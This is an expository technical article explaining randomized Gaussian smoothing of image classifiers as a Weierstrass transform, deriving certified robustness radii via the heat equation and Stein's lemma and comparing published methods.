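# Gaussian smoothing of classifiers as a Weierstrass transform

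## Adversarial examples, certified predictions and Gaussian smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning method for building a classifier with provably stable predictions. It runs an existing classifier, usually a neural network, on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and averages the results. For each input, one can then compute a distance within which the averaged prediction cannot change, which is generally impossible for the original network. The same average has a much longer history in mathematics, as the Weierstrass transform, and in signal processing, as a Gaussian low-pass filter. The question is how much of a smoothed classifier's behaviour these older theories explain.

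### Adversarial perturbations

An image classifier receives a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns one label from a fixed set. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to those numbers that makes the classifier return a different label. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reproduce the standard illustration, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but labels it a gibbon once a noise pattern too faint to notice is added. If f(x) is the label at input x, then x + δ is an adversarial example of size r when the length of δ is at most r and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

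Length here means Euclidean length, written ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, it would change each number by about two thirds of a brightness level.

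Perturbations like these rarely occur by chance, but they take little computation to find. Training a network already requires the gradient of its loss, the error measure that training reduces, with respect to the network's weights. An attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the image and moves the image a little in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this step many times, moving the image back within the allowed distance from the original whenever a step exceeds it.

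### Surviving attacks and proving stability

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means running such attacks during training and teaching the network the right answers. This makes networks harder to fool, but it is difficult to measure how much harder. When an attack finds no adversarial example within distance r, either none exists there or the attack was too weak to find one. Several defences looked sound until someone wrote a better attack. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of model distillation, which researchers proposed as a robust defence and others later broke.

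A certificate is a proof that the prediction for one input x is the same at every point within some distance of x, called a certified radius. The proof doesn't depend on how an attacker searches, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks that are certifiable by design, point out that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance to a flat boundary has a formula, but its certified radii are tiny if the boundary passes close to the data.

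For that reason, the usual measure, certified accuracy at radius r, combines stability with correctness. It is the fraction of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least r. This fraction never increases as r grows.

### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

A hard classifier returns only a label. A soft classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and its label is the class with the highest score. We can write f_c(x) for the score of class c at input x in both cases if we treat a hard classifier as giving its chosen class a score of 1 and every other class 0.

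The base classifier is whatever one starts with. Smoothing draws a noise vector z whose entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. It then replaces each score by its average over the noise:

p_c(x) = E[f_c(x + z)], where z ~ N(0, σ²I).

This is the smoothed score, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest score. With a hard base classifier, p_c(x) is the probability that the base classifier outputs c on a noisy copy of x, so smoothing amounts to a majority vote.

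Hard and soft versions of the same network can disagree after smoothing. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and three noisy copies of an image receive cat scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Votes favour cat by two to one. The average cat score is 0.40, so averaging the scores themselves favours dog. (Three copies are only for illustration. The definition averages over all possible noise, and in practice one estimates that average from a large sample.)

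For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528 inputs, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically has length σ√d, or about 194. Certified radii at that noise level are around 1, so the noise is a couple of hundred times longer than the perturbations that smoothing provably withstands. An ordinary network that wasn't trained on such noisy images may label them badly, so practitioners commonly train the base classifier on images with added noise.

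### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which most later work rests. Let pA be the smoothed score of the winning class at x and pB that of the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class at x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability to the corresponding threshold t. About 90 percent of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

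If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. If the other classes split the remaining 0.1 so that pB was only 0.05, R would rise to about 0.73. With the same σ, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a radius of only 0.13, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 1.16. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, but large radii require pA to be extremely close to 1 because Φ⁻¹ grows slowly before that point.

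The formula holds for any base classifier, regardless of its architecture or training, even if the classifier is discontinuous. It also does not depend on the dimension d. It still holds if one replaces pA by a lower bound and pB by an upper bound, which makes estimation from samples workable. Doubling σ doubles R only if the two scores stay the same, and they usually move closer together as the noise obscures the image, so adding more noise does not necessarily increase R.

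### How the bound reached its present form

Smoothing began as a heuristic defence, which Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed without proving any robustness guarantees.

Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first guarantee from differential privacy. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record in a database barely changes the distribution of its output. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Gaussian noise then ensures that each smoothed score at x is at most e^β times the score at x + δ, plus a small constant γ, and the same holds with x and x + δ exchanged. The values of β and γ depend on the length of δ relative to σ. Applying the inequality to both the winning class and its rival shows that the winning class still has the higher score at x + δ whenever pA > e^(2β) pB + (1 + e^β)γ. This argument gave the first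 certified classifier for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories that earlier certification methods could not handle.

Later in the same year Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii by measuring the shift with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, indexed by a number α > 1. Two Gaussian clouds with their centres δ apart have divergence α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²), and passing both clouds through the same classifier can only reduce it. Li and colleagues then worked out the least divergence that could change which class comes first. If the clouds are closer together than that, the prediction holds. The resulting radius L satisfies

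L² = sup over α > 1 of −(2σ²/α) · log(1 − pA − pB + 2M),

where M = (½(pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of the two scores.

The smoothed classifier is always more stable than either bound indicates. For the case above (σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1), a numerical calculation gives a radius of about 0.20 from the differential-privacy bound, 0.52 from the Rényi bound and 0.64 from the 2019 formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no radius larger than the 2019 formula's is valid if pA and pB are all one knows about the base classifier.

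### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Smoothing now has a serious competitor. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. Any network built from standard layers other than attention has such a constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows a useful value for it. The competing approach constrains each layer so that the whole network has L = 1 by construction. The certificate is then almost immediate: subtract the second-highest output from the highest and divide by √2 · L. (The outputs here are raw numbers, which need not lie between 0 and 1.)

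Brau and colleagues show why knowing the constant L matters more than having a large gap between the outputs. At one photograph from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, a standard network has a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanishes within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

They give smoothing only a qualified mark for certification in their comparison, because its certificates hold with high probability instead of certainty, and higher confidence requires more computation. A Lipschitz network needs one pass per image, while Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image through the base classifier. This took 110 seconds per image and allowed a 0.1 percent chance that the radius was wrong.

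Accuracy points the other way, at least on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the best results so far for networks of the Lipschitz type, from a model with two billion parameters. Set beside the smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019, a far smaller network, they look like this:

| Classifier | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
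| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

At radius 1, the seven-year-old smoothed classifier has much higher certified accuracy than the newer method. It is also ahead at radius 0.14, since its 49 percent certified accuracy at 0.5 guarantees at least 49 percent at any smaller radius. The comparison is rough because the smoothing figures come from 500 test images, but if anything it favors the newer method, because smoothing has also improved. Smoothing works with any base classifier, so researchers can swap in a better one. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) use a now-common recipe, in which an image-generating diffusion model removes the noise and a large pretrained network then labels the cleaned image. That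 network, BEiT, is a transformer, a design built on attention layers. The usual form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no Lipschitz-constrained transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong. Their proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but the programs that compute them round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier in which a model had certificates at radius 1.58 for 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded inside that radius. One recurring risk is a numerical routine that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, it underestimates the constant and makes every certified radius too large.

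### Convolution as a sliding average

One computes a smoothed score by sampling, but the score itself is a deterministic function of x. It is a convolution, which in one dimension is a weighted average that slides along a line.

Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 12, and a hard classifier gives class A the scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Replace each score by an average over five neighbouring positions, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At position 4 this gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Sliding the weights along, and leaving out the two positions at each end, one gets:

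| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With two classes, the smoothed classifier predicts A wherever A's averaged score exceeds one half. Averaging removes the isolated 0 at position 4 and keeps the real boundary between positions 8 and 9 in place. The original score can jump by 1 from one position to the next, but the averaged score never changes by more than 0.4. This limit depends only on the five weights, so it holds for any arrangement of zeros and ones. A certified radius relies on the same kind of limit on how much the averaged score can change.

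For a continuous input the sum becomes an integral. The convolution of a function f with a weight function k is

(f * k)(x) = ∫ f(x − t) k(t) dt.

Gaussian smoothing uses the bell curve k(t) = exp(−t²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) as its weight. Because the curve is symmetric, integrating f(x − t) or f(x + t) against it gives the same result, which is the average of f(x + z) over Gaussian noise z. For an image with d coordinates, the only change is that the weight becomes a product of d bell curves, one for each coordinate.

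## The Weierstrass transform and the part of a smoothed classifier it describes

Mathematicians call this Gaussian-weighted average the Weierstrass transform. For a function f of one variable and a noise level σ, it is

W_σ f(x) = (1/(σ√(2π))) ∫ f(u) exp(−(x − u)²/(2σ²)) du.

For a function of d variables the integral runs over all of d-dimensional space:

W_σ f(x) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) ∫ f(u) exp(−‖x − u‖₂²/(2σ²)) du.

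The transform takes a function and returns another function. The factor in front makes the weights add up to 1, so the transform leaves a constant function unchanged.

Karl Weierstrass used the transform in 1885 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes. Averaging with a very narrow Gaussian barely changes a continuous function f, because nearly all the weight in the average at x falls on points u where f(u) is close to f(x). The averaged function also equals a power series that converges everywhere, even if the original does not. Cutting the series off after enough terms gives the approximating polynomial. Randomized smoothing uses a much wider Gaussian, and nobody expects the averaged score to stay close to the original everywhere.

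In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues pointed out in an appendix that a smoothed score is the Weierstrass transform of the base score, and used the transform's smoothness to give a shorter proof of the certified radius. Jerry Li, a co-author, used the name (spelled "Weierstrauss") in the first heading of his November 2019 course notes, *Lecture 14*. These seem to be the earliest uses of the name for smoothed classifiers. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) uses the plainer name "Gaussian convolution" for the same operation.

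The name has since appeared in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) and in a paper on privacy by Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues, *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026). In the privacy setting, people release their data with Gaussian noise already added, and the transform describes the bias that this noise causes in later calculations. Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues therefore look for ways to undo the smoothing.

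### From an average over noise to a convolution

Write k for the Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance σ² in each coordinate. The smoothed score of class c then becomes a convolution in four steps:

p_c(x) = E[f_c(x + z)]

= ∫ f_c(x + z) k(z) dz, by the definition of an expectation

= ∫ f_c(u) k(u − x) du, substituting u = x + z

= ∫ f_c(u) k(x − u) du, because k(−t) = k(t)

= (f_c * k)(x).

*Sensitivity of the Hermite rank* (Bai and Taqqu, 2017) uses much the same approach in one dimension, and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) states the d-dimensional result.

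Only the step from k(u − x) to k(x − u) depends on the Gaussian's symmetry. In general, the expected score is f convolved with the mirror image of the noise density. For example, if the noise always equalled +1, the expected score at x would be f(x + 1), whereas convolving f with a spike at +1 gives f(x − 1). The density of Gaussian noise centred on 0 is its own mirror image, so the expected score is f convolved with the density itself.

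The substitution also explains why the limit on how much the averaged score can change holds for any base classifier. In the first integral, the classifier's inputs change with x. After the substitution, the values f_c(u) are fixed and only the weights change with x, as in the earlier example with five weights.

The integral also runs over many points that are not images. At σ = 0.5, an average of about 32 percent of the noisy pixel values lie below 0 or above 1 for a uniformly mid-grey picture, and more do for any other picture. The base classifier must give scores to these inputs too. If a program clips pixel values back into range before passing them to the network, the clipping is part of f_c, and the identity still holds.

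### Three conventions for the variance

Older mathematical work usually fixes the variance at 2. *From one-dimensional fields to Vlasov equilibria* (2016), a plasma physics paper, also uses this variance, with weight exp(−(x − y)²/4)/√(4π). Salman and colleagues use variance 1 and restore σ at the end. *Hermite rank, power rank and the generalized Weierstrass transform* (2016) also uses variance 1, with a footnote saying that the textbook it draws on uses 2.

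| Weight in one dimension | Variance | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²/4)/√(4π) | 2 | *From one-dimensional fields to Vlasov equilibria* |
| exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) | 1 | Salman and colleagues; Bai and Taqqu |
| exp(−x²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)) | σ² | Dufraiche and colleagues; Liang |

Mixing up the two variances gives wrong numbers. For a score that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the transform at x = 1 is 0.841 with variance 1 and 0.760 with variance 2. The general transform can be obtained from the classical one by rescaling the input axis. W_σ f(x) is the classical transform of y ↦ f(σy/√2), evaluated at √2·x/σ.

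The choice of 2 comes from the heat equation, u_t = Δu. Here u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, u_t is its rate of change over time, and Δu, the Laplacian, is the sum of its second derivatives in each coordinate. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) gives the standard solution for a starting temperature f, which is to convolve f with

(4πt)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x‖₂²/(4t)).

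Setting 4t equal to 2σ² turns this into the weight used for smoothing, so heat flow for time t is Gaussian smoothing with σ² = 2t. The classical transform is the temperature after one unit of time. A noise level of 0.5 corresponds to t = 0.125, and doubling the noise level takes four times as long. (Probabilists often write the equation as u_t = ½Δu, which gives σ² = t.)

So one can picture a class's score as an initial temperature, hot where the classifier returns the class and cold where it doesn't. The theorem as stated there requires a continuous starting function, but a hard score jumps at its boundary. The convolution still solves the equation at every t > 0, and as t shrinks to 0 it converges to the original score everywhere except possibly on the boundary.

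*Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) uses this correspondence to motivate penalising a network's gradient during training, on the argument that the penalty changes the network roughly as the heat equation would and so imitates Gaussian averaging. The link is only approximate and rests on a formal similarity between two equations, so a network trained this way is not the exact transform of the one it started from.

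### Two scores with exact formulas

A neural network's smoothed score has no closed formula, but some simple shapes do. The most important is the half-space. In one dimension, let the base score be 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = P(x + z ≥ 0) = P(z ≥ −x) = Φ(x/σ).

Smoothing turns the jump into a gradual slope whose width is proportional to σ. The smoothed score at the boundary is exactly one half for every σ, so with two classes the boundary doesn't move.

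The formula is the same in any dimension. For the half-space w·x + b ≥ 0, where w has length 1, the noise z affects the outcome only through w·z, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed score is therefore Φ(s/σ), where s = w·x + b is the signed distance from x to the boundary, negative outside the half-space.

An interval behaves less kindly. Give the points of [−1, 1] a score of 1 and all other points 0. The smoothed score is the probability that x + z lands in the interval:

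p(x) = Φ((x + 1)/σ) − Φ((x − 1)/σ).

At the centre this equals 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, which is 0.954 at σ = 0.5, 0.683 at σ = 1 and 0.383 at σ = 2. With two classes, the smoothed classifier returns the interval's class only where its score exceeds one half. The score is highest at the centre, and above σ ≈ 1.48 it is less than one half even there. The smoothed classifier therefore never returns that class above this σ, though the base classifier returns it throughout the interval.

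### Scores, images and labels

The transform acts on each class's score function, which is defined on the space of all inputs. A 1,000-class ImageNet classifier has 1,000 score functions, and smoothing transforms all of them with the same Gaussian.

Randomized smoothing averages the classifier's score over neighbouring images, in a space with one coordinate for every number in the image. The network therefore receives grainy images, not blurred ones. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the function it transforms is the image itself, with brightness as a function of two coordinates. The *Tunable Despeckling Neural Network* applies heat flow to the image in this way to remove noise.

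Smoothing a classifier is different from blurring its input image. Suppose a classifier returns "bright" if the value x₁ of a single pixel is at least 0.5. Blurring the image first would make the answer depend on the neighbouring pixels. By the half-space formula, smoothing the classifier gives "bright" the score Φ((x₁ − 0.5)/σ), which does not depend on the neighbours.

The Weierstrass transform also doesn't describe how the final label is chosen. It applies to each class's score, since labels can't be averaged: if cat, dog and frog are numbered 1, 2 and 3, an even split between cats and frogs would average to dog. The classifier then picks the class with the highest smoothed score. This step is nonlinear, and it can decide whether a class is still predicted after smoothing. At σ = 2, the class on the interval above has a smoothed score of 0.383 at the centre and loses to a single rival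 with 0.617. If the points to the left of the interval instead belong to one class and those to the right to another, each rival scores 0.309 at the centre, and the interval's class wins even though the transform of its score is unchanged.

A nonlinear step can also come before the average. In the terms of *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, hard smoothing turns a network's soft scores into hard votes before averaging, while soft smoothing averages the scores themselves. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) writes the hard version as an average of indicator functions, which are always 0 or 1. Both versions are exact Weierstrass transforms, but of different functions. *Lecture 14* points out that turning soft scores into hard votes loses information.

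Salman and colleagues connect soft scores and hard votes with a parameter β, which multiplies the network's raw outputs before softmax, the function that turns them into scores adding up to 1. At β = 1 these are the ordinary soft scores, and as β grows they approach hard votes. Changing β changes the function being smoothed but leaves the transform the same. In the earlier example, the three noisy copies had cat scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, which averaged 0.40, so dog won. At β = 10 their cat scores are about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.00, which average 0.59, so cat wins.

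For attacks, it also matters whether smoothing comes before or after the loss. An attack on a smoothed classifier tries to raise its loss, the negative logarithm of the smoothed score for the correct class. If cat is correct in the example, this loss is −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92. Averaging the base classifier's loss over the noise gives about 1.17 instead, because it applies the transform to the loss rather than to the score. Salman and colleagues report that attacks on the averaged loss had worked poorly, and they attacked the loss of the smoothed soft score instead. They then trained base classifiers on the resulting adversarial examples. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from the 49 percent of Cohen and colleagues to 56 percent. They chose the soft score because its gradient is easier to work with, but they computed their certificates for the hard vote.

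### Properties of the transformed score

The transform is linear: W_σ(af + bg) = a·W_σ f + b·W_σ g for any numbers a and b. Since the base scores add up to 1 at every input and the transform leaves the constant 1 unchanged, the smoothed scores also add up to 1. By linearity, the lead of class A over class B, p_A − p_B, is the transform of f_A − f_B.

It is also translation invariant, meaning that shifting the base score and then smoothing gives the same function as smoothing and then shifting. This depends on using the same σ at every input. If a method chose a different σ for each image, the smoothed score would still be an average at each point, but it would no longer be a convolution, and results that compare its values at two points would need a new proof.

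A smoothed score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at some input only if the base score is 1 everywhere except on a set of zero volume, because the Gaussian gives positive weight to every region, however distant. The formula of Cohen and colleagues gives an infinite certified radius at pA = 1, but this case never arises if the base classifier returns a second class on any region of positive volume. A single point carries no weight, so the base classifier's answer at x itself has no effect on the smoothed score at x. Smoothing therefore removes an adversarial example that is isolated in the strict sense, meaning one wrong point among correct ones.

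Every smoothed score is analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Bai and Taqqu prove this in one dimension by rewriting the transform as a Laplace transform, an integral against exponentials already known to be analytic. The result holds however rough the base score is, so smoothing turns even a hard score that jumps across a complicated boundary into a function with derivatives of every order.

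A hard base score is constant over large regions, but its smoothed version is analytic, so it cannot be constant on even a small ball unless it is constant everywhere. The smoothed scores therefore keep changing within a certified radius, although the label stays fixed. Analyticity also implies that the boundary between two classes, where p_A = p_B, has zero volume unless the two smoothed scores are equal everywhere.

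For very smooth functions f that don't grow too fast, there is an explicit series:

W_σ f = f + (σ²/2)Δf + (σ⁴/8)Δ²f + …

Dufraiche and colleagues use the series to calculate how noise distorts a loss function. The series fails for classifiers with hard scores. Every derivative of a hard score is 0 away from the boundary, so the series returns the original score without any smoothing. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common soft score, has derivatives that grow too quickly for the series to converge in general. The integral works for both hard scores and the logistic function.

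### Smoothing twice, and a "mixture" of Gaussians

Smoothing a function with noise level a and then smoothing the result with noise level b is the same as smoothing once with noise level √(a² + b²). This is because the two steps add independent Gaussian vectors to the input, and their sum is Gaussian, with the variances added. For example, noise levels of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5. In terms of the heat equation, letting heat diffuse for time s and then for time t is the same as letting it diffuse for time s + t.

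This rule settles what one recent method does. In 2025 Rostermundt and Anderson, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, proposed combining several noise levels σ₁, …, σ_K in one smoothed classifier. They define the noise as a sum of K independent Gaussian vectors, one for each level. In their experiments these vectors have mean 0 and the same variance in every coordinate, so the sum is a single Gaussian with noise level

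σ_total = √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²).

As defined, the method is ordinary randomized smoothing with stronger noise. The paper's result that the K steps can be applied in any order follows from the composition rule. Its certified radius is the usual formula with the largest σ_k in place of σ. This radius is valid for the sum but smaller than necessary, because σ_total exceeds every σ_k. In one experiment, the levels are equally spaced between 0.25 and 0.5. With ten levels, σ_total is about 1.21, so the usual formula with σ_total would give radii 2.4 times as large from the same scores. With 100 levels, σ_total is about 3.8.

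In a mixture in the usual sense, one picks a level at random for each noisy copy and draws the noise at that level only. The smoothed score is then an average of K different Weierstrass transforms, which no single Gaussian reproduces. Rostermundt and Anderson argue that the weaker noise adds samples closer to x, where the base classifier is more likely to be right. That reasoning fits a mixture, but adding the noise vectors together moves the samples farther from x. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, noise at level 0.5 has a typical length of 28, and the ten-level sum has a typical length of 67.

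Their results also point to a true mixture, though this is an inference because the paper does not specify how the code drew the noise. They report that accuracy on unperturbed images stays close to that of ordinary smoothing at the largest noise level, even when K is large. That would be very surprising at a noise level of 3.8, because in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when the noise level rose from 0.25 to 1.0.

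If the experiments did use a true mixture, the certificates are unproven, because the proof covers only the sum. The formula can fail for a mixture. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes, the input is at distance 0.1 from it, and the noise level is 0.25 or 0.5 with equal probability. The winning class has a smoothed score of ½(Φ(0.4) + Φ(0.2)) ≈ 0.617. The formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.617) ≈ 0.15, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.1.

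## How the transform's smoothness gives a certified radius

A certified radius depends on a limit on how much the smoothed score can change as the input moves. In the example with five weights, the limit was 0.4 per step and came from the weights alone. Gaussian weights also impose a limit, which follows from a formula for the gradient of the smoothed score. Salman and colleagues derived the radius this way for σ = 1. Keeping σ in every line of the derivation is useful because most of the errors in published versions concern where σ belongs.

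### The gradient of a smoothed score

Write f for the base score of one class and p for its smoothed score, so that p(x) = ∫ f(u) k(x − u) du, where k is the Gaussian density. The input x appears only in the weights, so only the weights need differentiating. Their gradient with respect to x is

∇k(x − u) = ((u − x)/σ²) · k(x − u).

Putting this into the integral and writing z = u − x for the noise gives

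∇p(x) = ∫ f(u) ((u − x)/σ²) k(x − u) du = (1/σ²) E[z f(x + z)].

Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma, after Charles Stein. The derivative can move inside the integral because f is bounded and the Gaussian weights fall off quickly. The base score does not have to be differentiable or even continuous.

For a hard classifier, the gradient is the average of the noise vectors divided by σ², where a vector is set to zero if its noisy copy doesn't receive the class. The gradient points from the input towards the average position of the noisy copies that do receive the class. At the centre of the interval [−1, 1], these copies are distributed symmetrically on both sides, so their noise vectors cancel and the gradient is zero.

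If the base score is smooth, the average of its gradient, E[∇f(x + z)], gives the same answer. For a hard score, this formula would wrongly give zero because the score is flat away from its boundary.

Stein's lemma also suggests an attack that needs no gradient of the network. The attacker draws noise vectors, multiplies each by the score it produces, and averages the results. Salman and colleagues found this attack weak in practice and suspected that the gradient estimate varies too much from sample to sample. A calculation for a hard classifier on CIFAR-10, which has d = 3,072 inputs, supports them. At the steepest point that a smoothed score can have, it takes about πd ≈ 9,700 noisy copies to reduce the random error to the length of the gradient. They used at most 128 copies, which leaves an error about nine times as long as the gradient. Their stronger attack differentiates through the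 network instead.

### One limit for all inputs

Let v be a direction of length 1. By Stein's lemma, the slope of p in that direction is

v·∇p(x) = (1/σ²) E[(v·z) f(x + z)].

In any dimension, v·z is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most E|v·z| = σ√(2/π). No slope can therefore exceed √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, so the smoothed score is Lipschitz with that constant. Salman and colleagues prove this for σ = 1 in the first of two lemmas in their appendix, and *Lecture 14* has the version for any σ.

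The constant is twice as large as it needs to be. The proof uses only |f| ≤ 1, so it also covers functions that equal 1 on one side of x and −1 on the other, and a score is never negative. Because the noise averages to zero, one can subtract ½ from the score without changing the expectation:

E[(v·z) f(x + z)] = E[(v·z)(f(x + z) − ½)].

The absolute value of f − ½ is at most ½, which halves the limit on the slope to 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ. This limit can't be lowered, because the smoothed score of a half-space, Φ(s/σ), has this slope at the boundary, where the signed distance s is 0.

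A Lipschitz constant L for all the smoothed scores gives a radius by a short argument, also in *Lecture 14*. Moving the input by r lowers the winner's score by at most Lr and raises any rival's by at most Lr. The winner stays ahead as long as 2Lr < pA − pB, so (pA − pB)/(2L) is a certified radius. The two constants give

R = σ√(π/8) · (pA − pB) ≈ 0.63σ(pA − pB) from the first lemma,

R = σ√(π/2) · (pA − pB) ≈ 1.25σ(pA − pB) from its sharpened form.

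*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) also uses the factor √(π/2) to rate classifiers. It multiplies the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by √(π/2), then averages the result over images from a generative model, a network that turns Gaussian noise into images. The formula for each image matches the sharpened radius at σ = 1, but *GREAT Score* applies it to the classifier's own scores without smoothing them, and presents the average as a certified lower bound on the average distance to an adversarial example.

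Without smoothing, nothing limits the slope. Consider a classifier that correctly labels numbers between 0 and 1 as below or above one half, always giving its answer a score of 1. The gap is 1 at every input, so the rating is 1.25, yet no input is more than 0.5 from the boundary. The rating may still be useful for ranking classifiers, and its rankings reportedly agree closely with those based on attacks.

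### Why the half-space is the extreme case

A single constant gives a loose bound because it allows the steepest slope everywhere, but a smoothed score can only be that steep where it equals one half. If it were equally steep at 0.99, a small step uphill would carry it above 1. The second lemma therefore bounds the slope at x in terms of the score p(x).

By Stein's lemma, this means choosing a base score f, with values between 0 and 1 and an average of p over the noise, that maximizes E[(v·z) f(x + z)]. For a hard classifier, f is 1 on a fraction p of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Only the copies scored 1 contribute their v·z to the expectation, so these should be the copies where v·z is largest.

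Suppose there are five equally likely noisy copies, with v·z equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two votes to place on different copies. Votes at −1 and 2 add up to 1. Moving the vote at −1 to 1 raises the total to 3, which is the highest possible. With a continuum of noisy copies, the same rearrangement puts every vote on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v, so the best base classifier is a half-space.

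The proof takes only a few lines. Let h be the score of the half-space where v·z ≥ t, with t chosen so that h also averages p over the noise. Since v·z/σ is a standard normal number, t = −σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other base score f with average p,

E[(v·z)(h − f)] = E[(v·z − t)(h − f)],

because h − f averages to zero. Inside the half-space, h = 1, so v·z − t and h − f are both at least 0. Outside it, h = 0, so both are at most 0. Their product is never negative, and the half-space therefore has at least as steep a slope as f.

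It remains to compute that slope. With a = Φ⁻¹(p) and φ for the standard normal density,

E[(v·z) h] = σ ∫ s φ(s) ds = σφ(a), integrating from −a to infinity.

Dividing by σ² gives a limit that holds for every base classifier:

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)))/σ.

At σ = 0.5, the steepest possible slope of the smoothed score is 0.80 where the score is 0.5, 0.35 where it is 0.9, and 0.05 where it is 0.99.

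Applying Φ⁻¹ to the score turns this varying limit into a constant one. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the chain rule gives

‖∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖₂ = ‖∇p(x)‖₂ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x))) ≤ 1/σ.

This is the second lemma: Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. (It leaves out base scores that are 0 almost everywhere or 1 almost everywhere, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite.)

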